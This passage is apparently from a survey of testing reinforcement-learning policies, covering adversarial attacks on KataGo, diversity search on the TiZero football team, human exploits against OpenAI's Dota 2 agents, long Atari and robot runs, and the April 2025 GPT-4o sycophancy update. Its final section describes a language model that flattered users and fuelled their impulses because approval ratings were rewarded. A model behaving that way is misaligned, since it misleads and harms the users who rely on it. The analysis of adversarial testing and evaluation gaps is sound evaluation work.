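The results of Ju and colleagues complicate this explanation. They trained their 19-by-19 Go networks on a million games between strong human players instead of by self-play, and the convolutional network still misjudged most of the attacks. So self-play isn't necessary for the weakness. A simpler possibility is that neither human nor self-play games contain enough rings to learn from.

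Rarity alone can't fully explain the weakness either. During the nine rounds, KataGo played nearly a fifth of its games against opponents that kept building rings, and it still lost to the next variation. Wu's hand-made examples illustrate the difficulty, since rings can differ in their size, their liberties, and the stones inside and around them. A training set can contain thousands of rings and still cover only a few of these combinations.

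### Measuring robustness by the cost of an attack

No Go program can play perfectly, so some opponent can always beat it. Tseng and colleagues therefore define a policy's robustness as the smallest amount of compute needed to train an adversary that wins a stated share of games while using no more compute per move than the policy does.

A natural benchmark for an adversary is the compute used to train the policy it attacks. Two identical copies of KataGo would each win half their games, so a 50% win rate against KataGo takes at most 100% of its training compute. An adversary that wins 97% of its games after using 10% of that compute has learned a way to win that takes much less compute than learning to play equally well.

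A successful attack gives only an upper limit on the compute needed to exploit a network. The original adversary shows that the 2022 network can be attacked with at most 10% of the compute used to train it, but a method that uses less may exist. A failed attack establishes neither an upper nor a lower limit.

The percentages also depend on which training the researchers count. The 9% for the larger ring includes all of the adversary's training from its random start. An attacker who already had the 2023 adversary, as attackers usually would after a repair, needed only the last 293 V100 days, or about 0.7% of KataGo's training compute. The transformer's 467% is also misleading, because the transformer had trained for only 563 V100 days, about a quarter of what the original adversary had used before it was first run against the transformer.

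Tseng and colleagues use two further standards. The first is whether the victim improves quickly against the adversary when it has more time to search. By this standard, the nine rounds helped against some attacks. One adversary won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Against the strongest adversaries, though, more search helped KataGo less than it would have against an ordinary copy of itself. The second standard is whether the victim avoids game-losing blunders that a person of ordinary skill would not make, and none of the defended programs met it.

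The adversary had 600 visits in these tests, slightly more than a victim with 512. Tseng and colleagues also tested three of their adversaries with less search and found that they could win without this advantage. They won between 55% and 91% of games with 64 visits, and between 13% and 29% without any search.

### When an attack fails

A trained opponent tends to keep using the first method that works. The passing adversary was already winning 99.9% of its games, so it could gain almost nothing by building rings. Wang and colleagues discovered the rings only after they blocked early passing. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to build rings. Finding several different failures at once requires another kind of search, such as the one researchers used on a football-playing team.

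The adversary can also learn a strategy that doesn't reveal a failure of the victim. While training the gift adversary, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it was prolonging games to the move limit, when the program scored the unfinished board. At one stage this happened in 59% of training games. The share fell to 22% when they counted such games as losses for the adversary, and reached zero only after they made the penalty larger than for any normal loss.

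An adversary that keeps losing is even harder to interpret, because the defence may be working or the adversary may have learned the attack badly. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the adversaries did poorly against KataGo at 16 visits or more, but the ninth adversary beat the KataGo versions from all three rounds, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier adversaries had probably become stuck on a poor version of the attack.

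The ninth-round adversary won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits. Two adversaries that had trained against the final KataGo from other starting points won only 4% and 5% under the same conditions, and both had stopped improving. A tester with only those two results could have reported that the defence worked at high levels of search.

A long training run without progress doesn't show that an attack will fail. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred V100 days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Tseng and colleagues started another adversary from a copy of KataGo. It made no progress in 50 million training steps, and they couldn't tell whether it would ever have improved.

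An adversary can fail against a network that has the weakness it exploits. The gift adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network searched with only four visits. Yet Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the positions the gift adversary creates. The adversary had probably learned to steer one particular network into those positions.

The original adversary lost all 400 games against the May 2023 network with search. By the rule of three, its true win rate is below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to that version of the adversary. After further training, the adversary won 188 of 400 games against the same network.

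## Many different failures of a football-playing team

KataGo's adversaries tended to settle on one way of winning, so researchers usually had to block the first weakness before they found a second. Quality-diversity search looks for many different failures in a single run. It sorts test situations into groups and keeps the worst failure found in each, so a severe failure in one group can't displace a milder one in another. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a search, MADRID, and applies it to TiZero, a team of policies that plays simulated football.

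### How TiZero learned to play

Google Research Football simulates 11-a-side matches that last five minutes, or 3,000 time steps. TiZero controls the ten outfield players, while a simple fixed program controls the goalkeeper. All ten players use the same neural network, but each acts on its own observations.

In *TiZero*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained the team for 45 days on a cluster with 800 CPUs. At first they placed the players and the ball close to the opponent's goal, so that even a beginner would sometimes score. The training then moved through ten levels of difficulty up to the full game. Throughout training, the opponents were earlier copies of TiZero.

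The finished team won 85% of its matches against a set of earlier programs and lost 6.5%. On a public leaderboard it won 95.8%. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025) still described it as a state-of-the-art method.

### A grid of difficult positions

In MADRID, a configuration is the starting positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. The search divides the pitch into 160 cells and sorts configurations by the cell that contains the ball. It also uses 51 reference policies to show what another team would have done from the same configuration. These are 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three rule-based bots that come with the game. The search keeps an archive with one place for each pairing of a cell with a reference policy, or 8,160 in total.

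The search works as follows:

1. Put randomly generated positions in some of the places.
2. Pick a stored position and the reference policy that goes with it.
3. Move the players and the ball by random amounts.
4. Play from the new position for up to 128 steps, about 13 seconds of a match, and measure how much better the reference policy does than TiZero. Average the result over four repetitions.
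5. Look up the place for the new ball position and the same reference policy. Store the new position there if the place is empty or if the new position has a higher score than the old one.
6. Repeat from step 2.

The score in step 4 estimates regret. Minimax-regret training, which can prevent failures like CoinRun's, compares an agent with the best possible policy. Nobody knows the best possible policy for football, so MADRID uses the reference policies instead.

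### Calculating regret

An episode scores 1 if the team under study scores a goal, −1 if it concedes one and 0 if neither happens. MADRID runs the episode with the reference policy playing against TiZero, then with TiZero playing against a copy of itself. Regret is the first score minus the second. Here is an example with made-up scores:

| Starting position | Reference against TiZero | TiZero against TiZero | Regret |
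|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker has the ball and a teammate is free | 1, 1, 0, 1 (average 0.75) | 0, 0, −1, 0 (average −0.25) | 1 |
| An opponent has the ball near goal with no defenders around | −1, −1, −1, −1 (average −1) | −1, −1, −1, −1 (average −1) | 0 |

Searching for high regret leads to the first position, where another policy shows that a better result was possible. Searching for low scores would lead to the second position instead, because TiZero always concedes there. But the reference policy also concedes every time, so the position is probably hopeless. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a similar test in some research on automated planning, which counts a policy as having a bug if another policy does better.

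Without such a comparison, a search can spend most of its effort on failures that nobody could have avoided. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), a study of simulated driving, classified the collisions that several search methods produced. Only about 24% and 31% of the collisions from two earlier methods were avoidable, compared with 40% to 84% from its own method, depending on the set-up and the driving program tested.

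Regret can reveal defensive errors as well as attacking ones. The reference policy may score against TiZero's defence from a position where TiZero's own attackers would not, or it may take TiZero's place and stop an attack that TiZero lets through. But if the reference policy neither attacks nor defends better than TiZero from a given position, the regret is zero even when TiZero's defence has an obvious weakness.

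Some positions may have scored high by luck, as in the search for difficult mazes, because each score averages only four repetitions and the archive keeps the highest. A tester should therefore run the final positions again.

### Errors that every reference policy shares

No reference policy can do better than the best possible policy, so apart from luck, the estimate is never higher than the true regret. A positive estimate is therefore evidence of an avoidable error. An estimate of zero is much less informative. Suppose a long pass to the far wing would lead to a goal nine times out of ten, but neither TiZero nor any of the references ever plays it. Then they all score nothing, and the estimated regret is zero even though the true regret is about 0.9.

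This is a real concern for MADRID, since 48 of its 51 reference policies are earlier versions of the policy it tests. They learned with the same rewards and against the same kind of opponents, so they may well share some of that policy's flaws.

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, bound the effect of using imperfect references. They test policies that manage computer networks, and estimate regret in each scenario against the best of several references. They prove that the scenario their search returns has a true regret of at least R − ε − δ. Here R is the highest true regret in any allowed scenario, ε is how far the search falls short of the highest estimated regret, and δ is how far the best reference falls short of the best possible policy in the worst scenario.

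If R is 60, ε is 5 and δ is 15, the search is guaranteed to return a scenario with regret of at least 40. If all the references do as badly as the tested policy in the worst scenario, δ is 60 and the guarantee is useless.

Their references are mostly hand-designed algorithms, which are less likely to share the tested policy's mistakes. One tested policy, Sage, decides how fast a computer should send data. On a fast connection that occasionally lost data, Sage slowed down so much that it sent 94% less data than BBR, a hand-designed algorithm, under the same conditions. An earlier version of Sage might have made the same mistake, and comparing the two would then not have revealed it.

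### What the search found in TiZero

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches. One drew a random position each time and kept no archive. Its average regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero did slightly better on average than the reference policies from random positions. The other kept an archive but filled it with new random positions instead of altering stored ones. It did nearly as well as MADRID at first, then fell behind, which suggests that making small changes to a bad position is a good way to find a worse one. They repeated the experiments with three random seeds, and a run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days.

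In about 90% of the positions that MADRID produced, a reference policy that was weaker overall did better than TiZero. The references scored a goal within the 128 steps about 70% of the time. As references, later versions of TiZero generally exposed larger regret than early ones, and the three bots were about as useful as versions from the middle of training.

MADRID found high-regret positions all over the pitch, but regret tended to be highest when the ball was near the goal that the reference policy was attacking. The short episodes probably explain part of this, because only goals affect the score and a team that starts in its own half has little time to score one. Mistakes in building up an attack could be just as common without showing up in these tests.

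Samvelyan and colleagues then watched the positions with the highest regret and described 11 kinds of error:

| Error | What TiZero did | What the reference policy did |
|---|---|---|
| Offside pass | Passed to a player who was clearly offside | Kept the ball, ran towards the goal and scored |
| Own goal | Shot into its own goal | Counter-attacked and often scored |
| Slow opponent | Let a slow-moving player past three defenders | Walked past them with the ball and scored |
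| Poor angle | Shot from a narrow angle | Moved to a better position first |
| No pass | Shot at the goalkeeper | Passed to a better-placed teammate |
| Shooting at a sprint | Had its shot blocked | Stopped sprinting before it shot |
| Hesitation | Waited until it lost the ball | Shot immediately |
| Missed chance | Ran away from a ball it could have reached first | Reached the ball and scored |
| Aimless running | Ran up and down with the ball | Attacked the goal |
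| Poor defending | Gave an attacker room to shoot | Closed the attacker down |
| Wrong direction | Ran back to defend, leaving its attacker alone | Moved its attacker into a better position |

The offside passes are surprising because TiZero's observations include markers for teammates who may be offside. Lin, Huang and colleagues also show TiZero's defenders moving up in a line to catch an opponent offside, so TiZero can apparently benefit from the rule in defence even though it breaks it in attack.

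TiZero's failure against the slow opponent is easier to explain. Its players always sprint, and its defenders try to block opponents instead of tackling them. If a team trains against copies of itself that also sprint, it gets little practice against players who walk. The bots could have provided that practice, but TiZero didn't train against them.

### One error can fill many cells

The archive has 8,160 cells, but the researchers described only 11 errors. MADRID guarantees variety in ball position and reference policy, but not in the type of error. A team that hesitates before shooting can do so from many parts of the pitch, so this one error can fill many cells. *SPHINX* (2026), a study of driving policies, makes the related point that different weaknesses can produce the same outcome score, so a high score doesn't identify the cause.

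Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, sorted tests by the policy's behaviour instead. In Lunar Lander, they used a grid based on where and how fast the spacecraft first touched the ground. With 5,000 tests, the grid search found about three times as many failures as random testing, and those failures filled nearly three times as many cells. But the spacecraft's final positions were less varied. The researchers suggest that it first touched down in many spots, then slid and hit the same edge of the landscape. If so, the grid counted one underlying problem many times.

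The benefit also depended on the task and the chosen features. On a two-legged walking robot, the same search found 30% more failures than random testing when it used one pair of features, but only 11.5% more when it used another. The failures it found there were no more varied than those from random testing. A second method, which looked only for new behaviour and ignored the reward, found anywhere from 90% more failures than random testing to about 20% fewer.

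*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took its features from the tested policy itself. It studied models that control robot arms from written instructions and were trained mainly on demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. The search varied the objects, lighting, colours and camera, and sorted the scenes into cells by the activity inside the model's network just before its first action, compressed to two numbers. Scenes that look different to a person but produce similar activity therefore share a cell. The compression is crude, since the two numbers capture only about half of the variation in that activity.

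They also filtered out impossible scenes without reference policies. The robot tries each scene four times, and the scene gets a score of zero if every attempt fails. Like WEDGE's rule for choosing layouts, this discards the most systematic failures along with the impossible scenes. Scoring by regret would keep a scene where the robot always fails if a reference policy could succeed there.

### Positions that play may never reach

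MADRID first places players at random over most of the pitch, whereas real teams keep some kind of formation. TiZero had seen some unusual positions in training, because its easier levels started near the opponent's goal and many episodes began with a spell of random moves. It also did better than the references from random positions, so unusual positions alone don't explain its failures. But MADRID then alters those positions thousands of times without checking whether a match could produce them.

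MADRID does not prove that play can reach the football positions in its archive. KataGo's adversary, by contrast, played complete games from an empty board, so every win proved that play could reach the losing position. TiZero's network also has a memory of earlier moments in the match, which is missing when the team is placed directly in a new position. The team might behave differently if the same position had developed during play.

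How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. A position that never occurs adds nothing to the failure rate in real matches, and the archive doesn't show how often its positions occur. An opponent could try to steer play towards a rare position, as KataGo's adversary did, but a football opponent can't decide where TiZero's players stand.

Some of the errors don't seem to need a rare position. Any opponent can slow down with the ball at any time, so a tester could have a team do this in full matches and count how many more goals it scores. Offside passes are even easier to check, because the tester can count them in recordings of ordinary matches. The own goals are harder to judge because they may depend on an exact arrangement of players. For those, the search could start from positions saved during real matches and limit how far it moves each player.

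Hè and colleagues let the network's operator specify which conditions are realistic, such as how much data a connection may lose or how quickly its capacity may change, and search only for scenarios within those limits. The search still found scenarios in which three controllers fell 43% to 64% short of their references' performance. Such limits exclude absurd scenarios, but a sequence of conditions can satisfy them all and still be very unlikely.

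### Using varied failures for repair

Samvelyan and colleagues left further training on the failures they found to future work. Zhao and colleagues did retrain their robot models, using successful attempts from the difficult scenes. For comparison, they retrained other copies on scenes from a search that looked only for failures, which tended to cluster around a few configurations. These are the success rates on difficult scenes that the diversity search had found but that they had kept out of its training data:

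| Model | Before | After failure-only search | After diversity search |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 54.8% | 36.9% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 47.2% | 55.6% | 69.1% |
| π0.5 | 38.0% | 70.5% | 81.8% |

This comparison favours the diversity search, because the test uses that search's own scenes. When tested on scenes from the failure-only search, two of the three models still did better if they had been trained on varied scenes. The exception was π0.5, which succeeded in 58.0% of attempts after training on varied scenes and 69.2% after training on the failure-only scenes. All three models also became slightly worse at the standard tasks after training on varied scenes. π0-FAST dropped the most, from 96.8% to 89.6%, and had also gained the least on the difficult scenes.

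Hè and colleagues used simple rules, rather than retraining, to adjust each controller's actions in risky states. They derived the rules from differences between what the controller and its best reference did in the failing scenarios. The first set removed 79% to 85% of the performance gap in the scenarios from their search, while performance under normal conditions stayed the same or improved slightly. Since the worst failures can hide lesser ones, they then searched again with the rules in place and used what they found to write a new set.

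## Dota 2 agents in open play and Atari agents in long runs

Samvelyan and colleagues used a computer search to find positions that TiZero handled badly. Developers can also invite people to try to beat an agent, as OpenAI did twice with agents that play the video game Dota 2.

In the full game, two teams of five players compete to destroy the Ancient, the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero and collects gold to buy items that strengthen it. Three lanes guarded by towers connect the bases. Weak computer-controlled fighters called creeps keep marching down each lane and attack any enemies they meet.

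### The one-against-one agent of 2017

OpenAI's first Dota 2 agent played a shorter, one-on-one version of the game, in which a player wins by killing the opponent's hero twice or destroying a tower. It learned mainly by self-play. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), it beat the former world champion Dendi 2–0 and the top professional Arteezy 10–0.

At The International, the game's yearly championship, OpenAI let players try to beat the agent by any means they liked. In more than 1,000 games, they found three kinds of exploit:

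| Exploit | What the player did | How it beat the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Creep pulling | Lured the agent's creeps away as soon as they appeared, until dozens were chasing the player around the map | The agent's tower slowly wore down and fell |
| Speed items | Started with two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace | The player was much faster than the agent, killed it early and then needed only one more kill |
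| Early blasts | Hit the agent with three to five "razes", a damaging spell, in quick succession at the start | The agent died before either hero had gained a level |

The early wins took a lot of skill, but several of the players who won had ratings between 6,000 and 7,000, far below Arteezy's 10,000.

A gap in training probably explains why the speed items worked against the agent. OpenAI had restricted the agent to a few dozen sets of items, so it never faced any others in self-play. The professional player Pajkatt had already beaten an earlier version by buying a magic wand, which restores health, unusually early. The agent was normally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent who bought a wand that early. OpenAI added that set of items to training and expected a similar fix to work for the new exploits.

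Creep pulling didn't need a forbidden item, so a copy of the agent could have discovered it. But it helps only after a long series of odd moves. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain that an agent is unlikely to learn a skill like this if small deviations from the right sequence reduce its reward. OpenAI doesn't explain why the agent was bad at surviving early blasts. Perhaps its copies had settled on a different opening, so it got little practice against such blasts.

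Self-play does remove some weaknesses. Shortly before the match against Arteezy, a new version of the agent was losing a lot of health at the start of each game because it was baiting its copies into attacking. With further training, the agent learned to counter the bait.

More variety in training helped too. OpenAI (2018) describes a test player who kept beating the one-against-one agent. The team then varied the heroes' health, speed and other properties more widely during training, and the player started to lose.

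### OpenAI Five and the public

OpenAI Five, the later system, played the full game with a copy of the same neural network controlling each of its five heroes. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in a version of the game limited to 17 of the 117 heroes.

OpenAI (2019) said it had known that the one-against-one agent was exploitable but didn't know how exploitable OpenAI Five was. To find out, it let anyone play against the agents from 18 to 21 April in an event called Arena. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them, losing 42 games to 29 teams.

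People abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games that OpenAI Five won, sometimes right after both sides chose their heroes. OpenAI counted these as wins because its agents never abandon a game. Many who left were probably losing, but a game abandoned right after hero selection doesn't test how the agents play. Excluding all abandoned games, OpenAI Five lost 42 of 4,117, or 1.0% instead of 0.6%.

### Ten losses to one team

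Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won 10 of the 42 games that the bot lost. The other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once.

If the agents had the same 0.6% chance of losing to every opponent, a team that played 30 games would win 0.17 of them on average, and ten wins would be practically impossible. The agents' chance of losing therefore depended on the opponent.

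A systematic weakness in OpenAI Five explains the team's ten straight wins better than skill does. A team exactly as good as OpenAI Five would win ten games in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, and a much better team seems unlikely, given that the world champions had just lost to OpenAI Five. The team also used the same plan throughout its streak. The 99.4% win rate is compatible with the agents losing nearly every game to one plan, if very few teams tried it.

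According to ONE Esports, the players' plan was to spread out over the lanes and attack buildings, which is known as split-pushing, while avoiding group fights with the agents. They killed the agents' creeps before they reached the human team's buildings, which are much harder to destroy when no enemy creeps are near. They used invisibility to attack a building and escape. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings and destroyed the Ancient quickly once it was exposed, because the agents were slow to defend it.

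OpenAI Five's training makes this weakness plausible. At one stage, Berner and colleagues noticed that the agents tended to move down a single lane as a group of five and fight whoever they met. The researchers then assigned heroes to random lanes in training and penalised them for leaving those lanes, though a later experiment suggested this wasn't necessary. The final agents still relied heavily on large group fights. Self-play would have given them little practice against a team that refuses to fight, just as it would have given TiZero little practice against slow opponents.

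PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* describes human players using invisibility to escape in an August 2018 match, and says OpenAI already knew the agents had trouble with it. The agents went on to beat the world champions without fully solving the problem.

The plan worked repeatedly partly because OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out. Every team faced the same policy, and players swapped ideas on Reddit and Discord. The first human win came after about 459 games. If the bots had a constant loss rate of 0.58%, the chance of their first loss taking that long would be about 7%, which is weak evidence that the players improved or that stronger teams joined later.

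### Did anyone find an easy exploit?

In GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found an easy-to-execute exploit like those that work against hand-programmed bots. The article's figures give his view some support, since the 115 people who beat OpenAI Five had an average rating of 6,500 and most held the game's highest rank. If the winning plan had been easy, more ordinary players should have won with it.

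But the public had only three days to find an exploit, and the average team played just over two games. KataGo's weakness went unnoticed through years of public play. An exploit that takes skill is still an exploit, since a strong team can use it whenever it likes. To test Brockman's claim properly, OpenAI could have taught the plan to teams of different strengths and counted their wins, or trained an adversary, as researchers did against KataGo.

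The Arena results are also compatible with the more pessimistic view of Sahni (2018), who argued that self-play has basic weaknesses that more training won't remove, but they can't confirm it because training had stopped. Brockman thought the agents could learn to deal with invisibility. OpenAI later trained another version, Rerun, which won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Since OpenAI Five preferred group fights, that record doesn't show whether Rerun could stop a team that avoided them.

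Some weaknesses came from outside the learned policy. Hand-written rules decided which items the heroes bought, and Brockman called such scripted parts a clear weakness that training would not change. Other weaknesses came from missing information. In a Reddit discussion that OpenAI team member nadipity started during the event, a player suggested that the agents couldn't see the wall of rock that one spell creates and noticed it only when they failed to walk through it. Another team member agreed that the agents' observations had gaps. In the 2018 match, one agent had stood still when such a wall blocked its way. More training with the same observations might have helped a little, but the obvious fix was to add the missing information.

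### How a time limit hides later behaviour

A Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes and then ends on its own. Some other games can go on as long as the player survives, so researchers usually stop the test at a fixed time. In Atari console games, a standard reinforcement learning benchmark, they have often stopped it after 5 or 30 minutes.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, object that a time limit makes good agents look the same. In Atlantis, for example, several agents survive the full 30 minutes and get about the highest score possible in that time, so the test can't show which of them would have failed after 40 minutes.

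Running more short episodes won't reveal a failure that takes an hour to develop. An agent with such a failure will pass 84 five-minute episodes and fail a single seven-hour run, although both tests total seven hours of play. The two tests would be equally informative if the agent were equally likely to fail in any minute.

Toromanoff and colleagues therefore proposed a test procedure called SABER, with the same rules for training and testing:

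- An episode can last up to 100 hours, but it ends if the agent goes five minutes without any reward.
- At each step there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a fixed sequence.
- The agent can use all 18 actions of the console and gets no signal when it loses a life, only when the game is over.
- The reported score is the average over 100 consecutive training episodes, not the score of the best agent seen during training.

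SABER also sets the human world record at 100%, replacing the usual comparison with a player who was far from the best. On a scale where random play scores 0% and that player scores 100%, the median world record is about 4,400%. Many of these records took several hours of play, so nobody could have matched them in 30 minutes.

They trained two agents, Rainbow and their own Rainbow-IQN, and measured each at three time limits on the 58 games with a known record:

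| | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, median score | 2.35% | 2.61% | 2.83% |
| Rainbow, games above the world record | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN, median score | 2.61% | 2.81% | 3.13% |
| Rainbow-IQN, games above the world record | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The time limit had hidden some successes. Rainbow-IQN learned to play Asteroids indefinitely in all five of its training runs, while Rainbow did so in none of its five. But in most games, extra time made little difference because the agents scored far below the record. Researchers had previously credited Rainbow with a median of about twice the human score. These agents are from 2019 and their scores are out of date, but a time limit can hide the same things in a better agent.

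### Loops, stalls and faults in the game

Long episodes also revealed agents that survived without making progress in the game. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level. The agent learned to collect the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues saw similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

One likely cause is that training clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. A large reward for finishing a level is then worth no more than a small bonus, so the agent has less reason to move on. SABER's five-minute rule doesn't catch these loops, because every bonus resets the timer. A tester would need a different oracle, such as one that counts an episode as a failure if the agent reaches no new level in an hour.

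The rule does catch agents that stall. In Tennis, an agent that plays at random loses many more points than it wins, so it learns not to serve. In other games, such as Breakout, the agent may never press the button that starts play.

But an agent can also get stuck because of a bug in the emulator, the program that imitates the console. In BattleZone, such a bug sometimes froze the game, and Toromanoff and colleagues found that more than 20 hours of random actions then produced no reward and didn't end the game. If random actions or another policy can get out of the same situation, the problem is in the agent's policy.

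A fault in the game can also make a good agent look bad. In Asterix, the score counter resets to zero at a million points, and the emulator treats this as a loss of a million points. An agent that was playing almost perfectly therefore ended with what looked like a random score.

### Robots that run for hours

A robot's mistakes can build up in the same way, for example if each cycle leaves an object slightly further out of place. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes a test for this that works however the policy was trained. The robot repeats one task for an hour, and nobody resets the scene unless they have to. The tester records an intervention if the robot exceeds the time limit for a cycle or an operator has to stop it, and the run resumes after a reset or restart.

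Even this test can miss late failures. If a robot needs help every ten minutes and each intervention includes a full reset, it never runs for more than ten minutes between resets. The longest stretch without help is therefore worth reporting alongside the total hours.

*RL-100* (2025) reports a longer run, in which a robot whose training included reinforcement learning on real hardware made juice in a shopping mall for seven hours without a failure. If failures come at a constant rate, the rule of three puts that rate below 3/7 per hour with 95% confidence, so the robot could still average about one failure every 2 hours and 20 minutes. The run is better evidence against failures that build up within a few hours, although it was one run in one place.

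### Separating the policy from its surroundings

If a frozen policy begins to fail more often, something other than the policy must have changed. In the Arena, the players may have improved. Dota 2 also changes, and an OpenAI team member said that the agents would fall further behind with every new version of the game. Failures after an update would not have been evidence that earlier tests had missed a weakness.

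Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list four ways in which conditions can change after deployment:

1. The agent's own actions change them. When the ride service Lyft sends a driver to a passenger, that driver is no longer available where they were before.
2. Outside events change them, such as new seasons, worn hardware or a game update.
3. People change what they want the agent to do.
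4. The agent meets situations that its training never included.

The fourth is hard to distinguish from a hidden weakness. Split-pushing existed before the Arena, and OpenAI Five would presumably have lost to it on the first day if a good enough team had tried it. A tester can check by rerunning the frozen policy under the old conditions. If it fails there too, the weakness was probably already there.

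When a robot fails during a long run, the tester can save the scene, recreate it, and restart the robot there. If the robot fails again, it probably can't handle that scene. If it succeeds, the original failure may have come from something that built up during the run, such as heat in a motor or, in a network with memory like OpenAI Five's, stored information about earlier events.

Behdin and colleagues argue that deployed policies should keep learning when they still receive a useful reward signal. Their examples include Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers train new versions on the programmers' responses and update it every one and a half to two hours. One update led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. But a policy that changes this often can develop new failures, and a long record of successes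 may come mostly from versions no longer in use.

Updates can also make a policy worse. *F4R* (2026) describes a robot that went through two rounds of use and repair. Its success rate at placing a cup on a coaster fell from 60% to 50% after the first round, then rose to 90% after the second. The fall could be due to chance if there were few trials. With 20 trials, for example, it would mean only two more failures.

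### What open play can't measure

Volunteers decided whether to play in the Arena, how often and what to try, and many left early. The 99.4% win rate therefore cannot be converted into a failure rate for any stated distribution of opponents. A different group of players might be weaker, or might all know how to split-push, and the result would be very different.

Open play also records only the failures that someone notices. A lost game of Dota 2 is obvious, but if a programmer accepts a Cursor Tab suggestion with a subtle bug, the system counts it as a success. A test that counts only interventions can also miss a robot that finishes every cycle but makes bad juice.

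OpenAI could safely invite thousands of people to look for unexpected plans that beat its Dota 2 agents, because losing a game hurts nobody. Testing a car or a medical system this way puts users and bystanders at risk. Chatbot users have also reported failures that a company's own tests missed, but only after receiving the bad answers themselves.

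## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, briefly explained what had happened and put the number of ChatGPT users at 500 million a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explained why the company's tests had missed the problem.

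### How ratings shape a language model

A language model is a policy. It observes the conversation so far, and its action is the next piece of text. A single response can count as an episode, with the conversation before it as the configuration.

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large amount of text and trains it to imitate good responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. When the signals disagree, their relative weights determine which kind of answer training favors.

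The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to like answers that agree with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who rate them, so their responses look better without being better.

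The update also added more recent data and changed how the model used its memory of the user. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two scores, and each of three changes adds 0.15 to the weight on approval:

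| Changes made | Weight on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.15 | 0.755 | 0.645 |
| Two | 0.30 | 0.710 | 0.690 |
| Three | 0.45 | 0.665 | 0.735 |

Training still favours the frank answer after any one or two of the changes and favours flattery only when all three are combined, so a developer who tests them separately sees no problem.

### What the tests showed

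OpenAI did test the combined model before releasing it:

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| User trial (A/B test) | Ratings, preferences and usage patterns of a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testing | Conversations with experienced staff | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |

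None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk for a while. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress.

Nobody had explicitly asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy either, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good quantitative results. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

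Testers' unease is weak evidence on its own, because almost any change in style will bother someone. But the testers were the only check that could catch a problem nobody had thought to measure.

### Why a trial of user approval could not expose the fault

Suppose users approve of 80% of flattering answers and 60% of frank ones, and an update raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 50%. Average approval rises from 62% to 70%, so the fault looks like an improvement in the trial. A trial with a hundred times as many users would only measure the same rise more precisely.

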